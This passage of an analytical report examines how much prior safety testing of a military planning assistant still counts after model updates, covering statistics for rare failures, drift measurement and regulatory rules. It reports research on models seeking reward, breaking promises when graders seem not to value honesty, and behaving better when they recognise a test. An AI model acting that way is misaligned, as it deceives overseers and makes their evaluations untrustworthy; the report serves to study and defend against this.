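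The increase was weaker and less certain on some tasks. The researchers checked several other explanations, including that later versions might remember the documents better, and concluded that none accounted for the results. The o3 that OpenAI released also had safety training, unlike the versions they tested.

The late version broke its promise least often when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An ordinary honesty test of such a model could therefore produce excellent results that depend on the model expecting its honesty to be graded. If the planning assistant's new version had the same tendency, its test episodes would differ from real use, and no choice of planning tasks could correct the difference. A clean new test would then be weaker evidence than the clean old one, even if both contained the same tasks.

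The invented texts in the experiment described what different authorities preferred and contained no examples of a model acting on those preferences, yet fine-tuning on them moved the late version's rate of broken promises between 9% and 87%. Doctrine and staff correspondence also describe what superiors reward, so fine-tuning on them could change how a headquarters' assistant plans, even if they contain no worked examples of planning.

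In a first attempt to reproduce the result on another model, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This kind of training therefore does not always produce reward-seeking, and a customer cannot infer reward-seeking merely from a vendor's statement that a new version had more of the training.

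Researchers have begun to work out when such traits spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe evolution. It splits the change in a trait's average level into two parts:

change in average trait = selection + transmission

Selection is the part of a trait's change that arises because outputs with the trait receive higher or lower rewards than others. Transmission is the part that comes from changes in the trait within each kind of output. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, researchers tracked a model's internal features during training. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which the feature changed, but not reliably with the size of the change.

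A trait can therefore spread even if nobody intends to reward it. Suppose that 10% of the assistant's draft plans skip the check for protected sites, and that a grader scores plans only on speed and completeness. Plans that skip the check average 0.6 and the others 0.5, because skipping it saves time. If each round of training scales the share of each type of plan in proportion to its average score, the share that skip the check rises to 11.8% after one round and 41% after ten.

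Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, offers a general framework for measuring these pressures. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward, because working out what the grader rewards can help on many tasks, while a narrow habit helps on only one. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. If this holds for commercial models, a vendor that trains on a wider range of tasks may make its model more capable and its test results less trustworthy.

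### Damage that comes from the judge

Most studies of fine-tuning use an automated judge to decide whether an answer is harmful, but the judge can make errors because the fine-tuned model writes differently. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 harmful or unsafe requests. Two of the datasets required answers of a single letter or word. Some models then answered the safety questions in the same way, having lost the ability to hold a conversation. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, wrongly flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

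Other conclusions depended on which safety questions the researchers used, and on whether they counted harmful answers or any answer that was not a refusal. When they counted harmful answers, harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the training data and then fell. After the last pass, both models with eight billion weights were close to their starting levels, one with four billion had improved, and only the smallest was worse on average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues saw a late collapse instead, so a team cannot assume that either an early or a late version of a fine-tune will be safer.

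Nikkumbh and colleagues checked their judge against human readers. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which version had produced them. All three found more unsafe answers after fine-tuning, with increases of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 percentage points, compared with 14.1 from the judge for the same training run. One of the researchers also read two samples and found increases small enough to be due to chance. The increase was probably real, but the judge's estimate was too high.

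After fine-tuning, the share of Korean answers to harmless requests that the judge flagged also rose by 5.5 percentage points, which suggests that the judge was partly reacting to a change in style. Subtracting this from the average increase of 12.7 points over three training runs leaves 7.2. For the planning assistant, 5.5 points of extra false alarms would mean 165 more flagged plans in a test of 3,000. Human reviewers could read them all and clear the good ones, though this would take time.

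They could not correct for harmful plans that the judge missed. In a sample of 150 Korean prompts, one reader marked 26 of the original model's answers as unsafe, of which the judge had flagged nine (35%). The reader marked 52 of the fine-tuned model's answers as unsafe, of which the judge had flagged 45 (87%). The sample included every prompt on which the judge's verdict had changed, which exaggerates the difference. Still, a judge can make a fine-tuned model look worse by comparison if it misses more of the original model's failures.

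That error would affect the old evidence as well as the comparison. If an automated judge caught only 35% of the planning assistant's harmful recommendations, 3,000 apparently clean episodes would show only that the old version failed less often than about once in 350 episodes. A headquarters that used such a judge would need people to reread a sample of the old version's unflagged plans before reusing the record.

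## Can a short comparison test show that old evidence still applies?

A headquarters that does not know what an update changed can run a *comparison test*, a limited test of the old and new versions on the same tasks. If the two versions behave alike, the headquarters will want to keep relying on the old version's 3,000 clean episodes. How well the test justifies this depends mostly on how often the failure occurs.

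### Testing whether a version is no worse

A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that two versions fail equally often, though it is commonly read that way. Suppose the old assistant gets a supply estimate wrong in 10 of 200 plans (5%) and the new one in 16 of 200 (8%). In tests of this size, two versions with the same failure rate would differ by three points or more about 22% of the time, so a standard significance test finds no significant difference. Yet at 95% confidence, the results allow an increase of up to 7 points, which would more than double the failure rate. A smaller test would be even more likely to find no significant difference, so a team could pass almost any update by testing very little.

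*Non-inferiority testing*, which is common in drug trials, reverses the burden of proof. The team chooses a *margin*, the smallest increase in the failure rate that it would refuse to accept. It then assumes that the new version is worse by at least that much unless the results rule this out. To check, it calculates a 95% upper limit for the increase and accepts the new version if the limit is below the margin. The new assistant does not pass with a margin of two points.

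The test can pass a version that is worse by the margin or more (a false acceptance) or reject one that is as good as the old version (a false alarm). The confidence level limits the chance of a false acceptance to 5%, but the team can make a false alarm less likely only by testing more. If both versions fail 5% of the time, the team needs about 1,470 plans from each for an 80% chance of passing.

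Using the same tasks for both versions can reduce that number. In a *paired comparison*, a task on which both versions succeed or both fail does not help to show which is better. Only the *discordant* tasks do, where one succeeds and the other fails. If a share d of the tasks is discordant and the versions are equally good overall, the number of tasks needed is about:

n = 6.18 × d / margin²

The constant comes from the 5% and 80% requirements. If the versions fail independently, d is 9.5% and the team still needs 1,470 tasks. If they mostly fail on the same tasks and d is 4%, the team needs about 620. Item churn therefore reduces the benefit of pairing, because it increases the share of discordant tasks.

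Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing each update on a fixed set of old tasks and on a fresh set from changed conditions. They also propose measuring drift as the share of requests where the old and new versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering or refusing. They note that this measure misses changes in content. If both versions answer a request with a plan, but only the new plan calls for striking a hospital, the measure records no drift.

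### When failures are rare

For harmful recommendations, catching a bad update takes much less testing than clearing a good one. If the update has raised the failure rate to 1 in 300, the team has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in 898 episodes. But to rule out every rate above 1 in 1,000 under the zero-failure rule, the team needs 2,995 episodes without a failure, as many as a fresh test requires.

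| True failure rate of the new version | Chance of at least one failure in 898 episodes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 95% |
| 1 in 500 | 83% |
| 1 in 900 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |

If a team rejects any version that fails during this test, a version that fails once in 900 episodes still has a 37% chance of passing, even though it misses the target. A version ten times better than the target has a 9% chance of being rejected.

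The old record does not reduce the number of new episodes the comparison needs. The 3,000 clean episodes are consistent with an old version that never fails. If it never fails, any increase equals the new version's whole failure rate. Ruling out an increase of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 2,995 clean episodes from the new version, however long the old test was. Pairing does not reduce that number, because the old version had no failures for the new one to share.

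Testing against a relative margin, such as "the new version fails no more than twice as often", takes many more episodes. To have an 80% chance of showing this for two equally reliable versions, the team would need about 51 failures in total. If each version fails once in 3,000 episodes, the team would have to run about 77,000 episodes on each.

A short comparison test can therefore save effort only if the team also assumes something about how updates behave. The mixture prior that required 728 clean episodes was based on the assumption that an update either leaves the old record valid or raises the failure rate to 1 in 300. The test can distinguish those two cases, but it cannot detect most versions that fall between them, so the team has to rule those out by assumption.

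### What past updates can show

The record of earlier updates is the obvious basis for such a belief, but it builds up slowly. As with the headquarters' own fine-tunes, after ten harmless updates in a row, the share of updates that make things worse could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If every share from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the next update has a 1 in 12 chance of doing harm. Showing that fewer than 1 in 100 updates do harm, at the same confidence level, would take 299 harmless updates in a row, or about 25 years at one a month.

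The 26% limit assumes that the team would have noticed a bad update. If the team tested each update on only 300 episodes, an update that raised the failure rate to 1 in 300 would have passed 37% of the time. That raises the upper limit on the share of such updates to 41%.

The short test relies on the belief that bad updates raise the failure rate to at least 1 in 300. A record of ten harmless updates can't support that belief, because it contains no information about how much a bad update would raise the rate.

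Past updates may also be a poor guide to the next one. The vendor may change its training method, and the headquarters may have skipped updates that looked risky, leaving a record of only the ones it trusted.

The most useful data on how real updates affect rare failures comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured nine kinds of disallowed content in ordinary ChatGPT conversations under four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Across the three updates, the rates rose 14 times and fell 13 times. Eight of the increases were by a factor of 1.5 or more, with at least one in each update. The rate of hateful content went from 11.4 per 100,000 replies to 38.0, then to 17.8 and 39.0. Its fall after the second update gave no warning that it would more than double after the third.

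Some of this movement may have come from users rather than the models. In a typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, although the largest changes came between models. OpenAI also changed system prompts during this period. Comparing models on fixed tasks avoids mistaking a change in the requests for a change in the model.

### Substitutes for counting rare failures

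Rare failures take a long time to count, so a team may measure something more common and use it to infer the rate of rare failures. This works only if an update affects both in the same way.

The planning assistant's reviewers could count milder failures, such as plans that do not mention a protected site near the route. In OpenAI's data, some related categories moved together. Harassment, hate, extremism and sexual content involving minors all rose, fell and rose again over the three updates, but help with violent wrongdoing moved in the opposite direction each time. Two unrelated categories would have a 1 in 4 chance of always moving together or always moving in opposite directions, so neither pattern is strong evidence of a link. The headquarters would need to measure several updates to learn which mild failures, if any, change along with harmful recommendations.

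Stress tests use difficult or hostile tasks to produce more failures. They assume that a version that does better under stress also does better in ordinary use. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real requests that previously led its models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked 13 cases in which the real rate of misbehavior had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly in only seven (54%). Three of the six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the test showed ties while the real rate rose, fell and rose again.

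Williams and colleagues had more success with replay. They cut off real conversations after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and graded the result. This predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 cases. Their forecasts of the rates themselves were off by a factor of about 1.75 on average, although one was 21 times too low, mainly because the replay did not reproduce the real system closely enough.

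They also compared replay with reusing the old rates directly, which meant predicting that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. Over 20 categories, replay was not better on average than the old rates, but it was better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The old rates were therefore good forecasts where little had changed, but those were fewer than half the categories, and nobody could tell which ones from the old rates alone.

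A headquarters could replay its officers' past requests in the same way. This assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, and it does not reduce the number of episodes needed. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. If harmful recommendations could arise only in tasks near protected sites, and those made up 10% of the work, the team could test just those tasks. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 there would take 299 episodes without a failure. This is far fewer episodes than testing all the work would require, but it is valid only if the new version has not started to fail in the other 90%.

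### Extrapolating from near misses

A model that gives a safe answer to a request may still have had some chance of giving a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the request's *elicitation probability*. They measure it for a few hundred requests and extrapolate from the ten riskiest to much larger numbers of requests.

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). If Q(n) is the score that only one request in n exceeds, it assumes that the highest scores follow a straight line:

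ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

The constants a and b come from the fit. On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in n. Suppose the riskiest of 10 planning tasks leads to a harmful recommendation once in 10,000 runs, and the riskiest of 100 once in 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Two more tenfold increases bring it down to 3.89, so the riskiest of 10,000 tasks should produce a harmful recommendation about once in 49 runs.

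Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, gives some reason to expect this kind of line. Jones and colleagues tested it on Claude models. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. An error of that size could change the assistant's estimated rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. They did not study what happens when the requests themselves change, and they warn that a forecast from ten values is sensitive to which requests happen to be sampled.

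The method takes little compute when a tester can read the probability of a particular harmful sentence directly from the model. A harmful plan can take countless forms, so the headquarters would have to run each task many times instead. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 on a single task takes tens of thousands of runs. The headquarters would also have to repeat the measurements on the new version, since an update can change the line.

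Other methods search for rare failures and correct for the search. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) found that this approach, called importance sampling, worked better in small models than extrapolating from the models' internal activity. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reaches rare events in stages. It finds the worst 10% of responses, generates prompts similar to the ones that produced them, finds the worst 10% of the new responses, and so on. Four stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. This can take as few as 200 runs.

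Eshra and colleagues' prompts, however, are strings of word fragments drawn from another model's vocabulary, and the failures they counted were excessively long or repetitive answers. They describe their results as reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. A headquarters could compare two versions on the same artificial prompts, but it would have no evidence that a change in the results predicts a change in its officers' plans.

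### An instrument for measuring drift

A comparison test also needs a known precision, or nobody can interpret a result of "no change". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, published in October 2026 by Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University, aims to provide such a test for disposition. The test has 30 questions on whether a model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs, and 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified, each in six wordings. It also includes 35 harmful requests. Another language model classifies the answers.

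Kaplan began with a *null test*, in which the same model answers every question twice, so the true difference is zero. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two readings on the first set of questions typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models and very little from the classifier, so adding questions would improve precision far more than improving the classifier would.

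The *minimum detectable drift* is the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. It was about three points for the steadiest model and up to 11 for the others, and between 11 and 23 for the harmful requests. Halving it takes four times as many questions. When Kaplan found no change, he also reported an *equivalence bound*, the largest change still consistent with that result. This is the same idea as a non-inferiority margin, applied in both directions.

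Kaplan tested whether the instrument could detect real drift by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical answers and varying the share that were subtly harmful. The table shows the change in how often the model declined extra resources or influence, compared with a version trained only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on, in points | Change with reasoning off, in points |
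|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A comparison test applies only to the reasoning setting it used. With reasoning on, the model trained on data with 75% harmful answers was within three points of the version trained on correct ones, and would have passed a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin. With reasoning off, the same weights were 30 points worse. In a separate experiment, even a few sentences of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the drift. If a vendor later lowers the default amount of reasoning, as Anthropic did with its coding assistant, drift that the test missed could appear in use.

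An overall score can also hide drift in individual traits. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points, although the change in the combined score was within the noise.

Kaplan argues that the judge doesn't have to be better than the models it assesses, because any bias that affects both versions equally cancels out in the comparison. That is true of equal biases, but an update can change the style of the answers and so change the judge's error rate, as happened with the Korean answers in the fine-tuning experiments.

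None of this is precise enough for the headquarters to assess rare harm. A drift of three percentage points is 30 times its target failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. By the same formula, distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 replies from each model. The experiments also tested deliberate fine-tuning of two small open models, not vendor updates.

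Kaplan also compared the models' internals, using directions in their activity that other researchers had associated with traits such as power-seeking. These readings moved steadily with the harmful share of the training data, even when reasoning kept the change from showing in the answers. But training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making the model's answers more self-interested. A shift in the internals shows that something has changed and may be a good reason to test further, but a team cannot use it to measure the harm. The method also requires access to the weights, which customers of commercial vendors do not have.

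### When the model recognises the test

Every comparison so far assumes that test behaviour relates to behaviour in use in the same way for both versions. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make test behaviour an unreliable guide to behaviour in use.

Suppose the old assistant recognises half of its test episodes as tests and always behaves well in those. In all other episodes, and in real use, it fails once in 500. Its failure rate under test is then 1 in 1,000. The new version recognises 90% of test episodes and fails once in 200 otherwise, so its rate under test is 1 in 2,000. The comparison would suggest that the failure rate had halved, when in real use it had risen to two and a half times the old rate. Running more episodes of the same kind would not correct this error and would make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion.

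Newer models seem to be better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. Google's score rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83 over three models. However, a model's score depends partly on which model wrote the records of real use. The method also measures what a model can do when asked, and a model may never consider the question unprompted.

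Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that, without being prompted, the model talks about being evaluated significantly more than earlier models did, and that it did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment. A customer cannot tell from this how much of the improvement would remain in real use. Evaluation awareness does not rise with every release, however. In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found slightly less unprompted awareness in a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5.

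Counting a model's remarks about being tested can miss cases where it recognizes a test but doesn't say so. Anthropic says that its Mythos 5 model does not always mention this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models and found that the internal activity of all six differed between test prompts and real ones.

A model's awareness of being tested has already prevented at least one comparison between versions. Anthropic had given earlier models a set of scenarios that tempted them into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it withheld the full results because the model often remarked that it was being tested. In its explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic adds that it does not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind. In September 2026, OpenAI added a similar warning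 to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and needs to be read alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

It is less certain how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises research in which altering a model's awareness changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the effect differed between models. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. In his own experiments, the questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others. A headquarters cannot assume that the effect is large or that it is the same in two versions.

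Models are less likely to recognise a test when its tasks are realistic. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, and it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. The headquarters could therefore replay genuine staff requests and check whether the old and new versions label them as tests equally often. This is harder for the cases that matter most. The UK institute's case study warns that test awareness may be unavoidable in high-stakes scenarios, because a model can reasonably suspect that nobody would really give it such a task. A planning assistant that handles real strikes every week has less reason to suspect this, but if its officers seldom ask about targets next to hospitals, the testers will have to invent most of those tasks.

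## What do rules and proposed procedures require after an update?

None of the main US military rules on AI specifies how much of the headquarters' 3,000-episode record still counts after an update. The policy that most clearly covers the headquarters' planning assistant is about how quickly the military should receive new models. The rules on retesting were mostly written for other kinds of systems.

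### The US military position

The Department of War (2026) set its 30-day aim in a strategy memo of 9 January from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the latest models can be in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. The memo requires the ability to update that fast but does not order every unit to switch every system by day 30, so a headquarters could arguably keep an older version while it tests the new one. But Hegseth also writes that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old", which is hard to reconcile with a four-month test.

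The memo covers general-purpose models. One of its seven leading projects is AI decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). The memo does not require a new test after a model update. Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* asked whether the military would need a separate effort to test a model before using it for decisions.

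The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) sets stricter rules for autonomous weapons. Changes made after a weapon's initial operational test must be tested appropriately to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. The directive organises this testing by operating state, which is the system's status at a given moment. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system. This implies that evidence on unchanged states carries over. A language model has no such list of states, so a team could not tell which states an update had left unchanged.

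Senior officials must also reapprove a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures fall outside the earlier approval. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's testing section.

The planning assistant is probably exempt from all of this, because the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies only to weapon systems and the assistant only drafts plans for officers. That could change if someone connected it to a weapon to cue or prioritise targets, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes those functions. The directive seems to have been in force in mid-2026, since Tan was still calling for an update to the Pentagon's definitions that July (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026).

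The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI, comes closest to what the headquarters needs. Programme managers must define in advance what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. Test plans must identify regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to catch new faults, and must explain how changes in performance relate to earlier results. The manual also calls for records of model versions and the ability to revert to an earlier one.

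However, the manual expressly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. The department intends to extend it to cover both when test procedures for them mature. Much of the manual would also be hard to apply to a commercial language model, because it calls for testers to seek access to the training data and trained weights. A later Department of War issuance still relies on the manual's parent instruction, 5000.98, so at least that instruction remained in use after the department's name changed.

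The Department of Defense also has a guidebook for testing during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). It recommends repeated testing as the system and the plans for its use change, including tests for unexpected behaviour and for whether users trust the system to the right degree. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the department's acquisition university, lists both the guidebook and instruction 5000.98. Because the guidebook is only advice, a headquarters under pressure to update can set it aside more easily than a requirement.

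In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would give the Pentagon more information about its vendors, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more would have to report security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding it to be material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information they had given was still accurate.

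Reports of worrying behaviour could help a headquarters judge a new model's disposition, if the Pentagon passed them on. But Vincent mentions no duty to announce or test a model update. At the pace envisaged in the memo, the military could adopt several new versions between two certifications. The bill was only a proposal in October. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes similar reporting duties as part of the annual defence authorisation bill, which would give them another way to become law.

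Britain's broader policy is JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers military AI in general and applies throughout a system's life, including after the first release. It makes designated senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry. It takes a risk-based approach and has no formula for how much weight to give an old test.

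### How other fields treat a changed system

Regulators of railways, medical devices and industrial safety systems have dealt with changed products for decades. Since 2025, the European Union has taken a similar approach to language models in its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act.

| Rule | What carries over | Who must show similarity |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems | The record of past use, if the system and its use are identical | Whoever wants credit for the record |
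| French rail's "at least equivalent" rule | The existing level of safety, as the standard to meet | The organisation making the change |
| US medical devices: substantial equivalence | The standing of a device already on the market, as a benchmark | The manufacturer |
| US medical devices: planned changes | The regulator's approval of a plan for future changes | The manufacturer, by following the plan |
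| EU code of practice | The risk assessment of an earlier model, in part | The model's provider |

IEC 61508 is strict about evidence from past use but more flexible about deliberate modifications. Engineers first do an impact analysis of what the modification could affect, then decide which parts to check again. That analysis would work for the assistant's tools and filters, but not for its weights.

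The French rule compares overall safety, so an improvement in one respect can offset a decline in another. That may be reasonable for a railway whose accidents all count in the same total. For the planning assistant, the rule could allow fewer dangerous convoy routes to offset more strikes near hospitals. The headquarters may not want to accept that, in which case it would have to set a separate limit for each kind of harm.

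Under the US rule, a new medical device must have the same intended use as an existing one, and any new technology in it must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. If the manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it must normally apply again. Since 2022, US law has allowed a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results it will accept. If the regulator approves the plan, changes that follow it need no new application.

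A headquarters could borrow this idea by agreeing on the tests and pass marks for its next model before the vendor releases it. That would save time after the release and prevent people who are eager for the new model from adjusting the pass marks once they have seen the results.

The EU code lets a provider skip some outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The provider must know the earlier model well. The new model must not score materially higher on relevant capability tests, and must have no known differences in design, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. A much more capable successor will often fail these conditions, and the 30-day aim is meant to deliver that kind of update.

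In most of these cases, the organisation that must show similarity also designed the product or controls the change, but the headquarters must show it for a model whose training it cannot inspect. Its contract could require the vendor to provide its own comparison of the two versions, although that comparison would not cover the headquarters' tasks.

Comparing each version only with the last one also allows small increases in the failure rate to add up. If the headquarters accepts versions with failure rates up to 10% higher than their predecessors', ten updates could raise the rate to 2.6 times its original level without any update breaking the rule. US law guards against something similar in medical devices. When a device has changed under an approved plan, later applicants may compare their products only with the version that existed before those changes. The headquarters should likewise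 compare each new model with the one that passed the full test. If the vendor has withdrawn that model, its saved plans are the only remaining basis for comparison.

### An audit of what an update reopens

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes a way to decide which parts of an old argument need new evidence. A decision to rely on the planning assistant depends on inferences from the team's 3,000 test tasks to the tasks officers will set, from the tested configuration to the one in use, and from draft plans to plans that officers have reviewed. Each inference may be sound on its own but fail to connect with the next.

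The *projectibility audit* checks these links one at a time. A result is *projectible* to a particular set of cases not yet observed if there is good reason to extend it to them from the observed cases. For each end of a link, the auditor records the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. Any mismatch between neighbouring links requires evidence to bridge it. For example, a study of the language model alone has a different object from a study of plans that officers have corrected.

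Combining two links can give the wrong answer even when they match in all five respects. Suppose the old assistant makes a harmful recommendation in 1 draft in 1,000 and officers catch 90% of these, so 1 in 10,000 gets through. The new version makes half as many, but its plans are more persuasive and officers catch only half of the harmful ones. Now 1 in 4,000 gets through, two and a half times as many as before. A team that tested the new model's drafts but reused the old 90% figure would expect 1 in 20,000. Reynolds gives a similar example in which lawyers easily spot a weak system's invented citations but overlook the cases that a stronger system leaves out.

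The audit gives each link one of three verdicts: supported, defeated or unresolved. Reynolds illustrates this with invented results for a law firm that tolerates serious defects in up to 3% of reviewed memos. For memos on one subject, 1 defect in 200 gives a 95% upper limit of 2.35%, so the claim is supported. For another subject, 18 defects in 200 defeat the claim. The claim is unresolved for a later version of the model because nobody has tested that version. The old verdict of "supported" therefore no longer covers the version in use after an update, although the update does not show that the assistant has become unsafe.

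After an update, a team needs to re-examine only the links whose object, conditions or assumptions the update changed. According to Reynolds, the team can often reuse its task definitions, rules for including cases, reference answers, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow. Claims about a model's outputs need new evidence if the model has changed materially. How much new evidence they need depends on the stakes, how little the user knows about the change, and how broad a use the claim is meant to support.

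This is a good guide to what a team should check, but Reynolds does not give a test for when a change is material, which is the hardest judgement. For a language model, changing a single sentence in the system prompt can be material. The audit also cannot turn a vendor's benchmark gains into evidence about the headquarters' own tasks. Reynolds calls local evidence from testing those tasks directly a *replacement* for the inference from the benchmark, because it supports the decision without showing that the benchmark predicted anything.

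### Release gates and expiry dates

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes a procedure for customers whose vendors update models without giving details. The customer first writes a *production contract*, a set of measurable rules for the model's behaviour in one application. The customer then groups test prompts by type of risk and runs each prompt several times on the new version. A *compatibility gate* compares each group's results with the contract and holds back the update for review if any group falls short. In an example for a coding assistant, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, every data file must have the right format, and there must be no security violations.

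For the planning assistant, one group could cover supply estimates, another the format of target coordinates, and a third harmful recommendations. Better supply estimates then could not make up for a failure on harmful recommendations.

The manual trial on Claude versions covered seven models and 25 prompts, with three to five runs of each prompt. It used the web interface, which did not give a fixed version number. Strict data formats often broke in the trial. In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python, and in another, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data. The trial supports testing each type of risk separately, but it does not show that the gates lead to good decisions, because its thresholds were set by intuition, without a statistical basis.

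A "no violations" gate means little unless it sets the number of tests. Clean results on all 25 prompts would have shown, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate for prompts of that kind was below about 11%. A contract for the planning assistant would therefore have to specify how many different tasks the new version must complete without a harmful recommendation.

Zhao adds an expiry date to reliability claims. A claim should record the versions of the service, the operational profile and the scoring method, along with a review date and the changes that would require an earlier review. Keeping these records separate helps a team see what it has to repeat. If only the judge has changed, the team can rescore the saved plans without rerunning the assistant. If only the mix of tasks has changed, it may be able to reweight the old results, provided the old test included enough of every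 kind of task.

Zhao suggests light monitoring between full tests, so that not every release needs a full test. Repeated decisions need their own rules, because retesting after a failure makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass. A version that just misses its target has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence, but if the team runs a fresh test after each failure, the chance of passing within five attempts is 23%. Zhao presents the scheme as a research agenda that nobody has yet validated.

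All these procedures depend on knowing which version produced which result. *Version pinning*, which means continuing to use one fixed version of a model, lets a customer run the old and new versions side by side and choose when to update. The rest of the service can still change. *Test Before You Deploy* cites a 2025 Anthropic report in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, although the interface customers used had not changed. The headquarters therefore needs a *change record* as well, covering prompts, filters, tools, serving arrangements and judges. If a vendor will neither freeze a version nor explain what changed, Reynolds recommends a narrower or conditional authorisation, and accepts that some uses may become impractical.

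### Three updates to the planning assistant

The audit gives different results for a new filter, a fine-tune and a new vendor version.

| Update | What survives | What the team must measure again |
|---|---|---|
| A new filter that only blocks plans | Tasks, scoring rules and the old model's saved drafts | Plans blocked by mistake; what the assistant and officers do after a block |
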